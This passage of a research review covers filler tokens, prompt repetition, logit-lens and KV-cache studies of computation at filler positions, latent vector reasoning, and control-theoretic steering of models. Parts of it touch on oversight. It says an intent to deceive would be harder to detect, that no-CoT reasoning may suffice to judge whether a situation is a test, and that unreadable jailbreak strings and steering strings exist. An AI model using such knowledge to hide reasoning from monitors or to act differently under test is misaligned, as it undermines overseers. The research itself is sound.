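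Baherwani and colleagues also examined a small gain in the older Qwen3-235B. With no example problems in the prompt, counting raised its multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. The researchers suggest that the filler may have altered how attention was spread over the text, or that the shift in position mattered. Because the gain remained when the filler positions had no access to the question, a gain from filler doesn't by itself establish that a model used those positions to reason about the question.

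### What a repeated question adds

Repeating the question is a less pure form of filler than adding dots, because the model sees the question's content again. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models the whole prompt twice and asked them not to reason. Repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly reduced it in none, though the threshold for significance was a fairly loose 10%.

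Their explanation is that a token in the first copy can attend only to what precedes it, whereas a token in the second copy can attend to the entire prompt. If a multiple-choice question lists the options first, the model has to process them before it knows what the question is. Repeating the prompt removes this limitation, and it did help more when the options came first. The gain was largest when the prompt listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rising from 21.3% to 97.3%.

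Full stops of the same total length didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated words. Repetition made little difference when the models could think step by step, with 5 improvements, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because written reasoning often starts by restating the question.

An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), found that repeating questions neither improves nor harms performance. According to Leviathan and colleagues, it repeated only the question, not the rest of the prompt. This may account for the difference in results, because if a passage comes before the question, repeating the question alone doesn't let the model read the passage again.

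Reading the problem a second time may also explain why some models in Greenblatt's tests gained from copies of it but not from counting. A model can benefit from a copy just by processing familiar text with more context, but it can benefit from a row of numbers only if it uses those positions for unrelated work. The strongest models can apparently do this, since Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gained about as much from counting as from copies.

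### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on nested arithmetic, four-digit multiplication, and counting the variables in a short piece of code. They used 17 kinds of filler, including counting, prime numbers, dots, random characters, and lists of animals or American states. Each kind was the same for every question, so it carried no information about the answer. The gains reached 13 percentage points. The table gives results for some of the models, each with ten example problems in the prompt and counting to 100 as the filler.

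| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
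| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The results for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic closely match Greenblatt's. Filler helped DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick with multiplication but not with arithmetic, so a model that can use filler on one task may not be able to on another. Counting variables was too easy for most models for filler to make a difference, but not for Qwen3-235B, which improved with every kind of filler.

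The table leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, whose accuracy on arithmetic appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7%. That figure is unreliable because the model often wrote out reasoning when instructed not to. When it was instructed to write out the counting itself, about 90% of its replies contained explicit reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies, and since models produce such reasoning more often on hard problems, the remaining problems were easier than average.

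Opus 4.5 gives an idea of how large this distortion can be. It reasoned in 61% of its replies and scored 67.4% on the rest. When the experimenters started its reply with "Answer:", it almost never reasoned, and it scored 57–58%. The interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't let experimenters write the start of a reply, so the scores for GPT-5.5 in the table may also be too high.

If only the extra positions mattered, every kind of filler would help equally, and this is roughly true for Opus 4.5. Almost all of the 17 kinds helped it and none did harm, although counting worked best and random characters helped only with arithmetic. The kind of filler mattered much more for Qwen3-235B, and the best kind depended on the rest of the prompt. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered its accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no example problems, but were among the most helpful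 kinds when the prompt had ten. In one set of runs, only 4 of the 17 kinds helped without examples, while all 17 helped with two examples.

Baherwani and colleagues take this variation as evidence that some tokens are more useful than others because of how the network represents them internally. Part of the variation may have a simpler cause: a string of random numbers after a question is unusual and could disrupt a model's answer, and examples in the same format would make it more familiar. In that case, some of the apparent gains and losses reflect how well the model handles the format.

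### When in training the ability appears

None of these models is known to have been trained on filler, so the ability must come from ordinary training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, traced its appearance in OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They gave each copy multiple-choice science questions from the ARC test, with and without 64 line breaks before the word "Answer:".

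The line breaks lowered accuracy for most of pretraining. The score with line breaks caught up with the score without them, and slightly overtook it, only well into the final stage, which makes up the last 5–10% of pretraining. During the next phase, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the line breaks added about one percentage point in all 14 copies tested.

The OLMo-2 results suggest that a model can learn to use extra positions late in ordinary training, without the pause tokens that Goyal and colleagues added. But one percentage point is only about 12 of ARC's 1,172 questions. The 14 copies are also versions of a single model answering the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be.

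Jang and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and found that the smallest gained the most. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved by up to 12.4 percentage points, while a Qwen model with 14 billion gained very little. The researchers suggest that extra positions make up for a shortage of parameters. Greenblatt found the reverse pattern, with the weakest models gaining nothing.

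The difference may come from the scoring. Jang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer letters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, SmolLM2 started at 41%, compared with 25% for guessing. Any change in layout may shift a weak model's preference among four letters, whereas a guess rarely produces the right number in a math problem. The study didn't test filler placed before the question, which would help separate the effect of layout from that of extra computation.

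Too much filler lowered scores in nearly all of the models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 67.5% on MMLU with 512 added spaces and 32.5% with 2,048. Jang and colleagues attribute the drop to training data, which seldom contains such long repetitions.

### How large the gains are

Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Written reasoning added about 45 percentage points to its score, while filler added about 6. Filler came much closer to matching written steps in Pfau and colleagues' 2SUM-Transform experiment, but that task was designed to be parallel and the network had trained for it.

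Another way to express the gains is by how long people take on the same problems. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions without letting them reason in writing. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time a person takes with a calculator, pencil and paper. The model's time horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50%.

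GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes, meaning that without written reasoning it answers half of the questions that take a person that long. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the number of tokens that o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, needs for a question. By that measure, GPT-5.5 can do without written reasoning what takes o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. Many of the human times are estimates by another language model, but the trend remained roughly the same when the researchers used only measured times.

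The horizon without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a wide margin of error (167 to 691 days). Kwa and colleagues earlier estimated a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. At those rates, the horizon with written reasoning quadruples in the time the horizon without it doubles. The trends separate after GPT-4 because, according to Ward and colleagues, most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

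On this scale, Greenblatt estimates that repeating the problem lengthens a capable model's horizon by a factor of about 1.3, and that filler tokens reach the same maximum gain in the strongest models. If the horizon doubles every 373 days, this gain equals about five months of progress. Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* put Opus 4.5's horizon at 3.5 minutes on math problems and found a shorter doubling time of nine months. At that rate, the gain would equal less than four months of progress.

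Ward and colleagues consider three minutes of reasoning enough for some single decisions, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably too little for a complex long-term plan. If the trend continues, the horizon would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. They regard their figures as a lower bound, since other prompting might yield higher ones.

GPT-5.5 is the newest model in these tests, and stronger models have followed it. The existing problems can't show whether these stronger models gain more from filler than Opus 4.5 did, because GPT-5.5 already solves nearly all of the arithmetic and multiplication problems without filler.

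## What the network computes at filler positions

Accuracy scores show that filler helps some models, but not what happens at the filler positions. To find out, researchers need the network's hidden states, which they can't get from closed models such as Claude and Gemini. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) therefore studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They gave the models questions with known intermediate results and looked for those results in the hidden states at the filler positions.

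### Four kinds of question

The questions came from four tasks:

- One-fact addition: "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?" The model has to recall 14 and add 62.
- Two-fact addition: the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, or 74 + 6.
- Letter position: the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The capital is Chandigarh, so the answer is "h".
- Systems of equations: given bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, find 2cad − 29. The values along the way are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. The prompt also defines variables that the model doesn't need.

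Each prompt contained five solved examples with filler, then the question, the filler and the word "Answer:".

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% | 72% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two-fact addition | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Letter position | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Systems of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

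The equations produced the largest gains for both models, though Kimi K2 had an easier version. Each step in solving them needs the result of the one before, but the gains are compatible with the limit on depth because four short steps can fit into DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers. On two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 gained only 3 points overall. Counting filler changed 9% of its answers from wrong to right, so it presumably changed a fair number of others from right to wrong.

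Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet all helped about equally on one-fact addition. Scrambled numbers or letters also helped, but accuracy levelled off about 10 points lower. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler can be almost anything that doesn't disrupt the model.

They also tested Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing, but suppressed its written reasoning. Filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. When the model had to produce the filler itself, it followed the required format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, accuracy was 29% without filler, 39% with 25 dots and 46% with a count to 25. Only 1% of all attempts contained written reasoning, so discarding those attempts can't explain the gain.

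### Where the answer position reads from

At each layer, a position divides its attention among earlier positions, with weights that add up to 100%. In DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gives 70–90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler. Filler changes how it divides the rest. Without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, the question gets 3–4% at that layer, and the dots together get 13% when there are ten and 18% when there are a hundred.

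The dots place 5–12% of their attention on the question in the middle layers, and later dots place about 20% on earlier ones. Information can therefore pass from the question to the filler and then to the answer. Attention weights don't show what information passes this way or whether the answer depends on it. Some tokens receive attention without contributing anything useful, and a hundred extra dots might do the same.

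### Reading hidden states as words

To compute the probabilities of the next token, a language model multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score called a logit. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers:

scores at layer ℓ = W × h_ℓ

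Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and W is the matrix. The result shows which token the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a 12-layer model with the input "A B C A B", where the token C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rank first at the last layer.

The review also explains two weaknesses of the method. The hidden states of earlier layers may not be in the format that the matrix decodes. Even a clear reading shows only that the information can be recovered from the hidden state, not that the model uses it.

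Brauer and colleagues applied the lens at every layer and filler position and checked how often the highest-scoring number was one of the intermediate results. In two-fact additions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. For tungsten plus carbon, the lens would show 74, then 6, then 80. With ten dots, the first number was clearest at the label "Filler:", before the dots began, where the lens detected it in 79% of cases. At their best positions, the second number was detected in 58% of cases and the sum in 88%.

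When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers still appeared at the filler positions but the sum did not, which shows that the model recalled the facts and failed to add them. When the researchers combined the readings from the whole filler region, the two strongest numbers included the sum for 22% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 2% of its incorrect ones. In questions about capital cities, by contrast, the name of the capital was harder to find when the answer was wrong, so the model had probably failed to recall it in some of those cases.

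The researchers ran most of these analyses on compressed copies of the models that store most parameters in 4 bits each. A more precise copy of DeepSeek V3 gave nearly the same readings on two-fact addition, as did a different lens that accounts for how later layers transform a hidden state.

### Transplanting stored states

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the lens finds by replacing the information at the filler positions. At every layer, a transformer computes two vectors, a key and a value, from each position's hidden state. The key determines how strongly later positions attend to that position, and the value is what they read from it. The software stores both in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. An experimenter can overwrite the stored vectors for the dots without changing those for the question.

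Suppose the question in one prompt, the donor, is the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76. The question in the target prompt is the atomic number of carbon plus 62, which is 68. The experimenter copies the donor's stored vectors for the dots into the target's run and checks how highly the model now ranks 76 as the next token. If those vectors held nothing specific to the question, the rank should hardly change.

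In 500 such pairs with 100 dots each, the donor's answer rose from about rank 96 to rank 11. The target gave the donor's answer outright in 13% of pairs, and in 22% of those where the donor had been right and the target wrong. The test also worked for values the model had to calculate. In 409 pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the target's answer in 35% of these pairs, but only 6% switched to the donor's answer. Most of the other changes made the answer wrong.

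A third version tested whether the answer depended on the positions picked out by the lens. The donor and target shared one element and differed in the other. When the first element differed, transplanting all 53 filler positions raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the lens had found the first number raised it by 65, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12 and never produced a swap. The results for the second number were similar. This is much stronger evidence than the lens readings alone, because it shows that the answer depends on the positions where the number is readable.

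The dots therefore affect the answer, but full swaps were rare. One likely reason is that the answer position can still attend directly to the original question. DeepSeek V3 gets 54% of one-fact additions right without filler, so it doesn't need the dots for every answer.

### Decoding without knowing the answer

The heatmaps that Brauer and colleagues made with the lens require knowing which number to look for. They also devised a way to recover intermediate results without that knowledge, and without training anything:

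1. Apply the lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers.
2. Subtract the average reading for that layer and position across all the questions, which removes tokens that always score highly, such as formatting words.
3. Add up the remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

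In one example, the list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "Np", 5 and 93. These point to boron and neptunium, the elements with atomic numbers 5 and 93.

For questions the model answered correctly, the table shows how often the correct intermediate result was among the top two candidates. For two-fact addition, both numbers had to be in the top two. For the equations, the target was the middle value (79 in the example).

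| Task and model | Token list alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

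To test whether the judge could score well just by guessing what such questions usually involve, the researchers gave it the list from a different question, and its accuracy fell to about 1%. They then tested what Sonnet contributed on two-fact addition. When they gave Sonnet only the numbers from the list, its accuracy on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39%.

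Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge only selects candidates from the list. That seems a little too strong, since 39% is far above chance. The judge presumably inferred some atomic numbers from the element names. Those names also came from the hidden states, so the method still recovers information from them, but the 82% partly reflects the judge's knowledge of chemistry.

The equations give a judge no such help, and it added nothing there. The middle value was the easiest step to read in the equations, appearing among the top five numbers in 95% of cases. The product after it appeared in 86%, the final answer in 65%, and the starting value, which the prompt states, in only 22%.

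### Filler compared with written steps

Brauer and colleagues used the equations to compare filler with written reasoning in DeepSeek V3. They applied the lens to 500 examples without filler, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with written steps. Without filler, the whole chain of values appeared at the answer position, with the early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

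Filler therefore looks like one ordinary forward pass spread over more positions. If the network were silently working through a derivation, one dot would complete the first step and a later dot would start the next step from the bottom layer using that result, which a standard transformer can't do. The two numbers in two-fact addition appear at different positions, but neither depends on the other, so the network can recall them in parallel. The comparison with written steps rests on how averaged heatmaps look for one task, and the researchers don't claim that it proves the two methods use different algorithms.

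All four tasks are short and have intermediate results that a word or number can express. The lens can miss computation in attention patterns or in parts of the hidden state that don't correspond to tokens. A plan or an intention to deceive would be harder to find than an atomic number, and nobody had trained these models to hide their computation.

Baherwani and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B on counting variables in code, where a list of animals helped much more as filler than Fibonacci numbers did. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the average hidden state over the filler. At layer 75 of 94, the probe was right 70% of the time with animals, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler, compared with 20% for guessing.

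They also copied hidden states from the animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers. Copying at any of the layers tested up to layer 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in performance, but copying from layer 70 on recovered none. High recovery is expected at the lowest layers, where copying is almost the same as giving the network the animal names. The decline suggests that the useful information has moved from the filler to later positions by about layer 70. But filler can't always help this way, because on multiplication the same model kept its small gain when the filler positions couldn't attend to the question.

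### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models are trained to carry results back to the bottom layer without writing words. In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input at each intermediate step, instead of choosing a token. The training starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces those steps with vectors one at a time (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*). CODI, a method by Shen and colleagues, trains a version that writes its steps together with one that uses vectors, and aligns their hidden states at a key token.

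Unlike filler, these vectors add depth, as written tokens do. They also save time by replacing a longer written text. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) argues that discrete tokens can provide similar savings.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2 Small. On grade-school math problems, the model scored 34.1% with Coconut, 16.5% when it answered immediately and 42.9% when it wrote out its steps. On ProsQA, a logic test with statements such as "every A is a B", it scored 97.0% with Coconut, about 20 points more than with either alternative. The researchers suggested that the vectors let the model explore several paths through the statements at once.

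Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a simpler explanation for the result on logic. When they removed all the vectors, the models nearly always gave the same answers. Coconut models that had also learned from the same training data to answer immediately did just as well when they did so. The advantage therefore seems to come from the training, not the vectors.

On math problems, the models did need at least some of the vectors. In one problem, a man fetches 5 pails of water in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, each holding 5 litres, and the model has to find the total number of litres. The model answered 85 with zero or one vector, 55 (the correct answer) with two, 165 with three, and 55 again with four or more.

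Dilgren and Wiegreffe then used the logit lens to look for the expected steps in these vectors. In one problem, a woman solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lens showed 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum. When allowed to use numbers from the question as well, a search program found a complete correct solution in 65–93% of correctly answered problems. It found one in 24–36% of incorrectly answered problems, while solutions to unrelated problems turned up in at most 8%. Longer solutions were harder to find. In an earlier version of the study, the rate for Coconut fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step solutions, though few problems had five steps.

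This evidence is correlational, and the steps may be readable only because both methods train on written solutions. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested the first concern with a control model. They trained it on the same schedule as Coconut, but with learned placeholder tokens, a kind of trained filler, in place of the vectors. The lens found intermediate results in this model more often than in CODI, even though the control model feeds no vectors back. Readable steps are therefore not evidence that a model reasons by feeding vectors back.

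Removing the vectors gave clearer evidence. On math problems, it lowered Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. But it raised accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1% for a version of Coconut trained with its stages partly mixed, so the vectors can also reduce accuracy.

The control model also allows a direct comparison between trained filler and vectors. On math problems, Aswal and colleagues measured GPT-2 Small's accuracy at 26.4% with placeholders, 35.7% with Coconut's vectors and 41.9% with written steps. This ranking is what one would expect if placeholders add only width. On the logic test, placeholders came much closer to the vectors (95.4% against 98.0%), but the models hardly needed either there.

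## How far a short string can steer a model's output: "What's the Magic Word?" and later work

Tokens before an answer can add computation or carry results, but they can also make one output more likely than another. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how far a few added tokens can determine what a model writes next. They used control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to bring a system to a desired state by choosing its inputs. Soatto and colleagues had already applied it to language models but considered only meaningful sentences, whereas Bhargava and colleagues allowed any sequence of tokens, including gibberish. The field has grown quickly since 2023, according to *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026).

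### The model as a controlled system

In control theory, a system has a state, an input that someone can choose, a rule for how the state changes, and an output. For a language model, the state is the text so far. At each step the controller, who may be a user or a program, either supplies a token or supplies nothing:

- If the controller supplies a token, that token joins the end of the text.
- If the controller supplies nothing, the model generates a token and adds it instead.

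The output is the last few tokens of the text. The text itself is the state, and it grows at every step, unlike the state of an aircraft, which has a fixed number of quantities. The controller and the model also take turns, whereas a pilot's commands and the forces on the aircraft act at the same time.

In these terms, a trace is an input if an experimenter inserts it, but part of the system's own dynamics if the model writes it, because the controller supplies nothing while the model is writing. Bhargava and colleagues note that their definition covers chains of thought, since the output can simply be read at a later step.

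An output y is reachable from a fixed text x₀ if adding some input string to x₀ makes the model generate y. Strings that write y where the output should be don't count. The model always generates its most probable next token, so whether a given string produces y has a definite answer. The reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) contains every output reachable from x₀ with at most k added tokens.

A model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every starting text. Nobody can check this, because there is no limit to the number of texts. Bhargava and colleagues therefore define a version that they can measure on a collection of pairs, each consisting of a text and a target output. The model is k-ε controllable on the collection if

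Pr{y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)} ≤ ε

which means that at most a fraction ε of the targets are out of reach with k tokens. If 10 tokens are enough for 97 pairs out of 100, the model is controllable on those pairs with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

### When no string of a given length is enough

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an added string can change the output of a single attention layer. At each position, the layer gives every token it can attend to a positive raw weight, divides these weights by their total, and uses the results to average the tokens' value vectors. The output at a position in the fixed text is therefore the sum of a contribution from the added string and one from the fixed text.

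Suppose the aim is to make this output equal some target vector. The fixed text's contribution may have a part that is orthogonal to the target, meaning at right angles to it. The output can match the target only if the string's contribution cancels that part. According to the theorem, the target is unreachable if, at any position i in the fixed text,

‖x⊥ᵢ‖ > k × γᵢ, where γᵢ = (e^α / gᵢ) × σᵥ × Mᵤ

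The symbols have these meanings:

- x⊥ᵢ is the part of the output at position i that is orthogonal to the target when the layer receives the fixed text alone. The bars around it denote its length.
- k is the number of tokens in the string.
- gᵢ is the total raw weight that position i gives to the fixed text.
- e^α is the most raw weight that position i can give to any one token of the string.
- Mᵤ is the length of the longest vector in the string, and σᵥ is the most by which the layer can stretch a vector when it computes a value. Their product limits the size of any value in the string.

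The exponent α equals σ_q × σ_key × Mᵤ × Mₓ / √d. σ_q and σ_key are the largest factors by which the layer can stretch a vector when it computes a query and a key, respectively. A position's query is the vector that the layer compares with other tokens' keys to set the raw weights. Mₓ is the length of the longest vector in the fixed text, and d is the number of entries in a key.

The limit grows with k because the weights add up to 100%, so each extra token in the string can take weight from the fixed text. Suppose that gᵢ = 20, e^α = 2 and σᵥ × Mᵤ = 1, so that γᵢ = 0.1, and that the orthogonal part has length 0.55.

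| | 5 added tokens | 6 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Most raw weight the string can get | 10 | 12 |
| Its largest share of attention | 10/30 = 33% | 12/32 = 37.5% |
| Most it can contribute | 0.33 | 0.375 |
| What is left of the orthogonal part | 0.55 × 20/30 = 0.37 | 0.55 × 20/32 = 0.34 |
| k × γᵢ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Can the string cancel it? | No | Possibly |

With five tokens, the string is too weak even at its greatest influence. With six, the theorem no longer rules the target out. A larger gᵢ lowers the limit, so a fixed text that attracts more attention is harder to override. (A remark in the paper's appendix has this the wrong way round.)

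The theorem can rule out a target but can't show that one is reachable. The limit is also loose if the layer stretches vectors much more in some directions than in others. The theorem covers only one attention layer, whereas a language model has dozens, with other operations between them. Extending the result to a whole model is an open problem, so the theorem can't settle whether some string would make a real model produce a given word. Bhargava and colleagues used experiments to investigate that question.

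### What ten tokens could do in 2023

"What's the Magic Word?" tested three open-weight models: Falcon-7b and Llama-7b, with 7 billion parameters each, and Falcon-40b, with 40 billion. The fixed texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage and target token, an automated search looked for a string of up to 10 tokens that, placed before the passage, made the target the most probable next token.

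Some targets were the words that came next in the article, and others were the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. The rest were drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary, so most of them would have been absurd continuations.

| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
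| Token of random rank | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The figures for the true next token come from 5,000 passages for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. Those for the 75 most likely tokens come from only 25 passages (10 for Falcon-40b), and those for random targets come from 616 pairs.

With four added tokens or fewer, some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely. Among the random targets that the search reached, those near the bottom of the ranking needed strings about as long as those near the top. Very probable targets never needed a long string, but otherwise initial probability hardly predicted the length required. The share of targets out of reach fell roughly exponentially as the strings grew longer.

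All of these percentages are lower limits because they count only the targets for which the search found a string. Suitable strings may exist for other targets, so more than 46% of the random targets may be reachable.

The experiments covered a single output token and no chain of thought. Bhargava and colleagues list controlling models that write chains of thought as an open problem. A string placed before the passage can change all of the passage's hidden states, because every token of the passage can attend to it. Intermediate text comes after the question, so it can't change the question's hidden states and can only add new ones that the answer position can attend to. The percentages may therefore differ for strings placed where a reasoning trace would be.

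### Sixteen bits for the target, 160 for the string

The results show that text can change an output without being an argument for it. The search selected strings only by their effect on the probability of the target output, regardless of whether the string made sense or the target was true. The same search could be used to look for a string that makes a model answer 15 to the pen problem, or one that makes it answer 16.

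This limits what we can learn about traces from the experiment, because whoever ran the search already knew the target. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so naming one takes 16 bits. A string of 10 tokens can carry 160 bits, enough to name the target ten times, and picking one of 75 likely candidates takes only a little more than 6 bits. In the pen problem, the string "The answer is 15" would give the answer openly, while a string of gibberish might give it in a way nobody would recognize.

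Because the strings have enough capacity to encode the answers, success in this experiment can't distinguish a string that helps a model find an answer from one that encodes it. This capacity doesn't prove that the strings worked as coded answers. A shortage of strings can't explain the search's failures on random targets, since there are 2¹⁴⁴ strings of 10 tokens for every possible target. Either the search missed the strings that worked, or none of them did.

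A model that writes its own trace has no target answer to work from. The trace depends on the question, the model's parameters and any random choices in token selection. If 65,536 answers were equally likely and the trace contained no information about which was right, steering strongly towards one answer would give the right one once in 65,536 attempts on average. To steer towards 15 on one problem and 27 on the next, the model has to do some of the computation that distinguishes the two answers before or while it writes the trace. Training that rewards correct answers can use known answers to search for traces that lead to them, but only for the training questions.

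A trace can also help without favouring any particular answer, as filler does when it is the same for every question. Such filler can't supply the answer to each question, so a modest gain from it on unseen questions can be better evidence about how intermediate text works than a 97% success rate from strings chosen to produce each particular answer.

### Traces as learned additions to the prompt

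Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a trace may work as a learned "prompt augmentation", and describe the idea as speculative. It belongs to their wider case against treating traces as reasoning. For a task prompt T, they suppose that there is some added text PA that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

LLM(x) is what the model writes after the text x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves the task T. If T is the pen problem, PA can be any text that makes the model more likely to answer 15.

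The useful addition may differ from task to task, so the model has to learn a function that selects one:

PA = f_θ(T, LLM)

Here θ stands for the learned parameters. In a reasoning model, the network that answers the question also computes this function by writing the trace. The formulas don't require PA to be readable. Kambhampati and colleagues point to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks contain strings that no person can interpret, and others work by shuffling a request or randomly changing its capitalization.

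The results of Bhargava and colleagues seem to support this proposal, but their search solved an easier problem. It had access to the text, the model and the target, whereas f_θ has only the task and the model. Even if some string leads to 15, a network might not be able to learn to find it without knowing that the answer is 15.

Jailbreaks are more like reasoning traces, because whoever writes one doesn't need to know the exact output. But a jailbreak only has to get the model to comply with a request that already describes what to produce, which is simpler than what a trace has to do. The strings are good evidence that unreadable text can change how a model handles a task, but much weaker evidence that it can supply the intermediate results of a long calculation.

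Another difficulty is that the inequality holds for any text that helps. The line "4 × 6 = 24" is a prompt augmentation if it makes 15 more likely, and so is a row of dots for a model that can use dots. The proposal is therefore compatible with the view that a trace carries out a calculation. It is a rival explanation only if we add that traces help by putting the model into a favourable state and that the results written in them don't matter.

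Evidence from filler tokens counts against that stronger claim, at least for hard problems. In Greenblatt's tests, written reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 far more than a fixed counting sequence did, so most of the gain came from text that could vary with the problem. On a long serial problem, the text also has to carry intermediate results, which the model must work out to compute f_θ. Producing the trace is then most of the work of solving the problem, even if the trace is unreadable.

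Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest that a trace brings an unfamiliar problem closer to what the model saw in training, and that its length need not reflect the problem's difficulty. In one of their experiments, a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for trivial mazes with no walls. This fits the suggestion about length, but it is less clear that the traces usefully brought these mazes closer to the training data, since the model failed on them.

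### How well ordinary requests steer a model

People usually steer a model by asking for what they want, and asking again if the result is wrong, rather than by using a string from an automated search. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested how much control this gives. They treated a conversation as the controlled system and measured a property of the model's reply, such as a story's formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A value is reachable from a given opening message if some sequence of user messages leads to it.

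To estimate the reachable values without looking inside the model, they divide the scale into N intervals and draw m requests at random. Suppose that each draw has a probability of at least p of producing a reply in a certain interval. All m draws then miss that interval with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such interval is at most N times as large, and to keep it below δ requires

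m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

with at least N draws in any case. For 10 intervals, with p and δ both at 5%, 104 requests are enough. The method makes no assumptions about the model except that the property has a limited range. It disregards values that come up more rarely than p.

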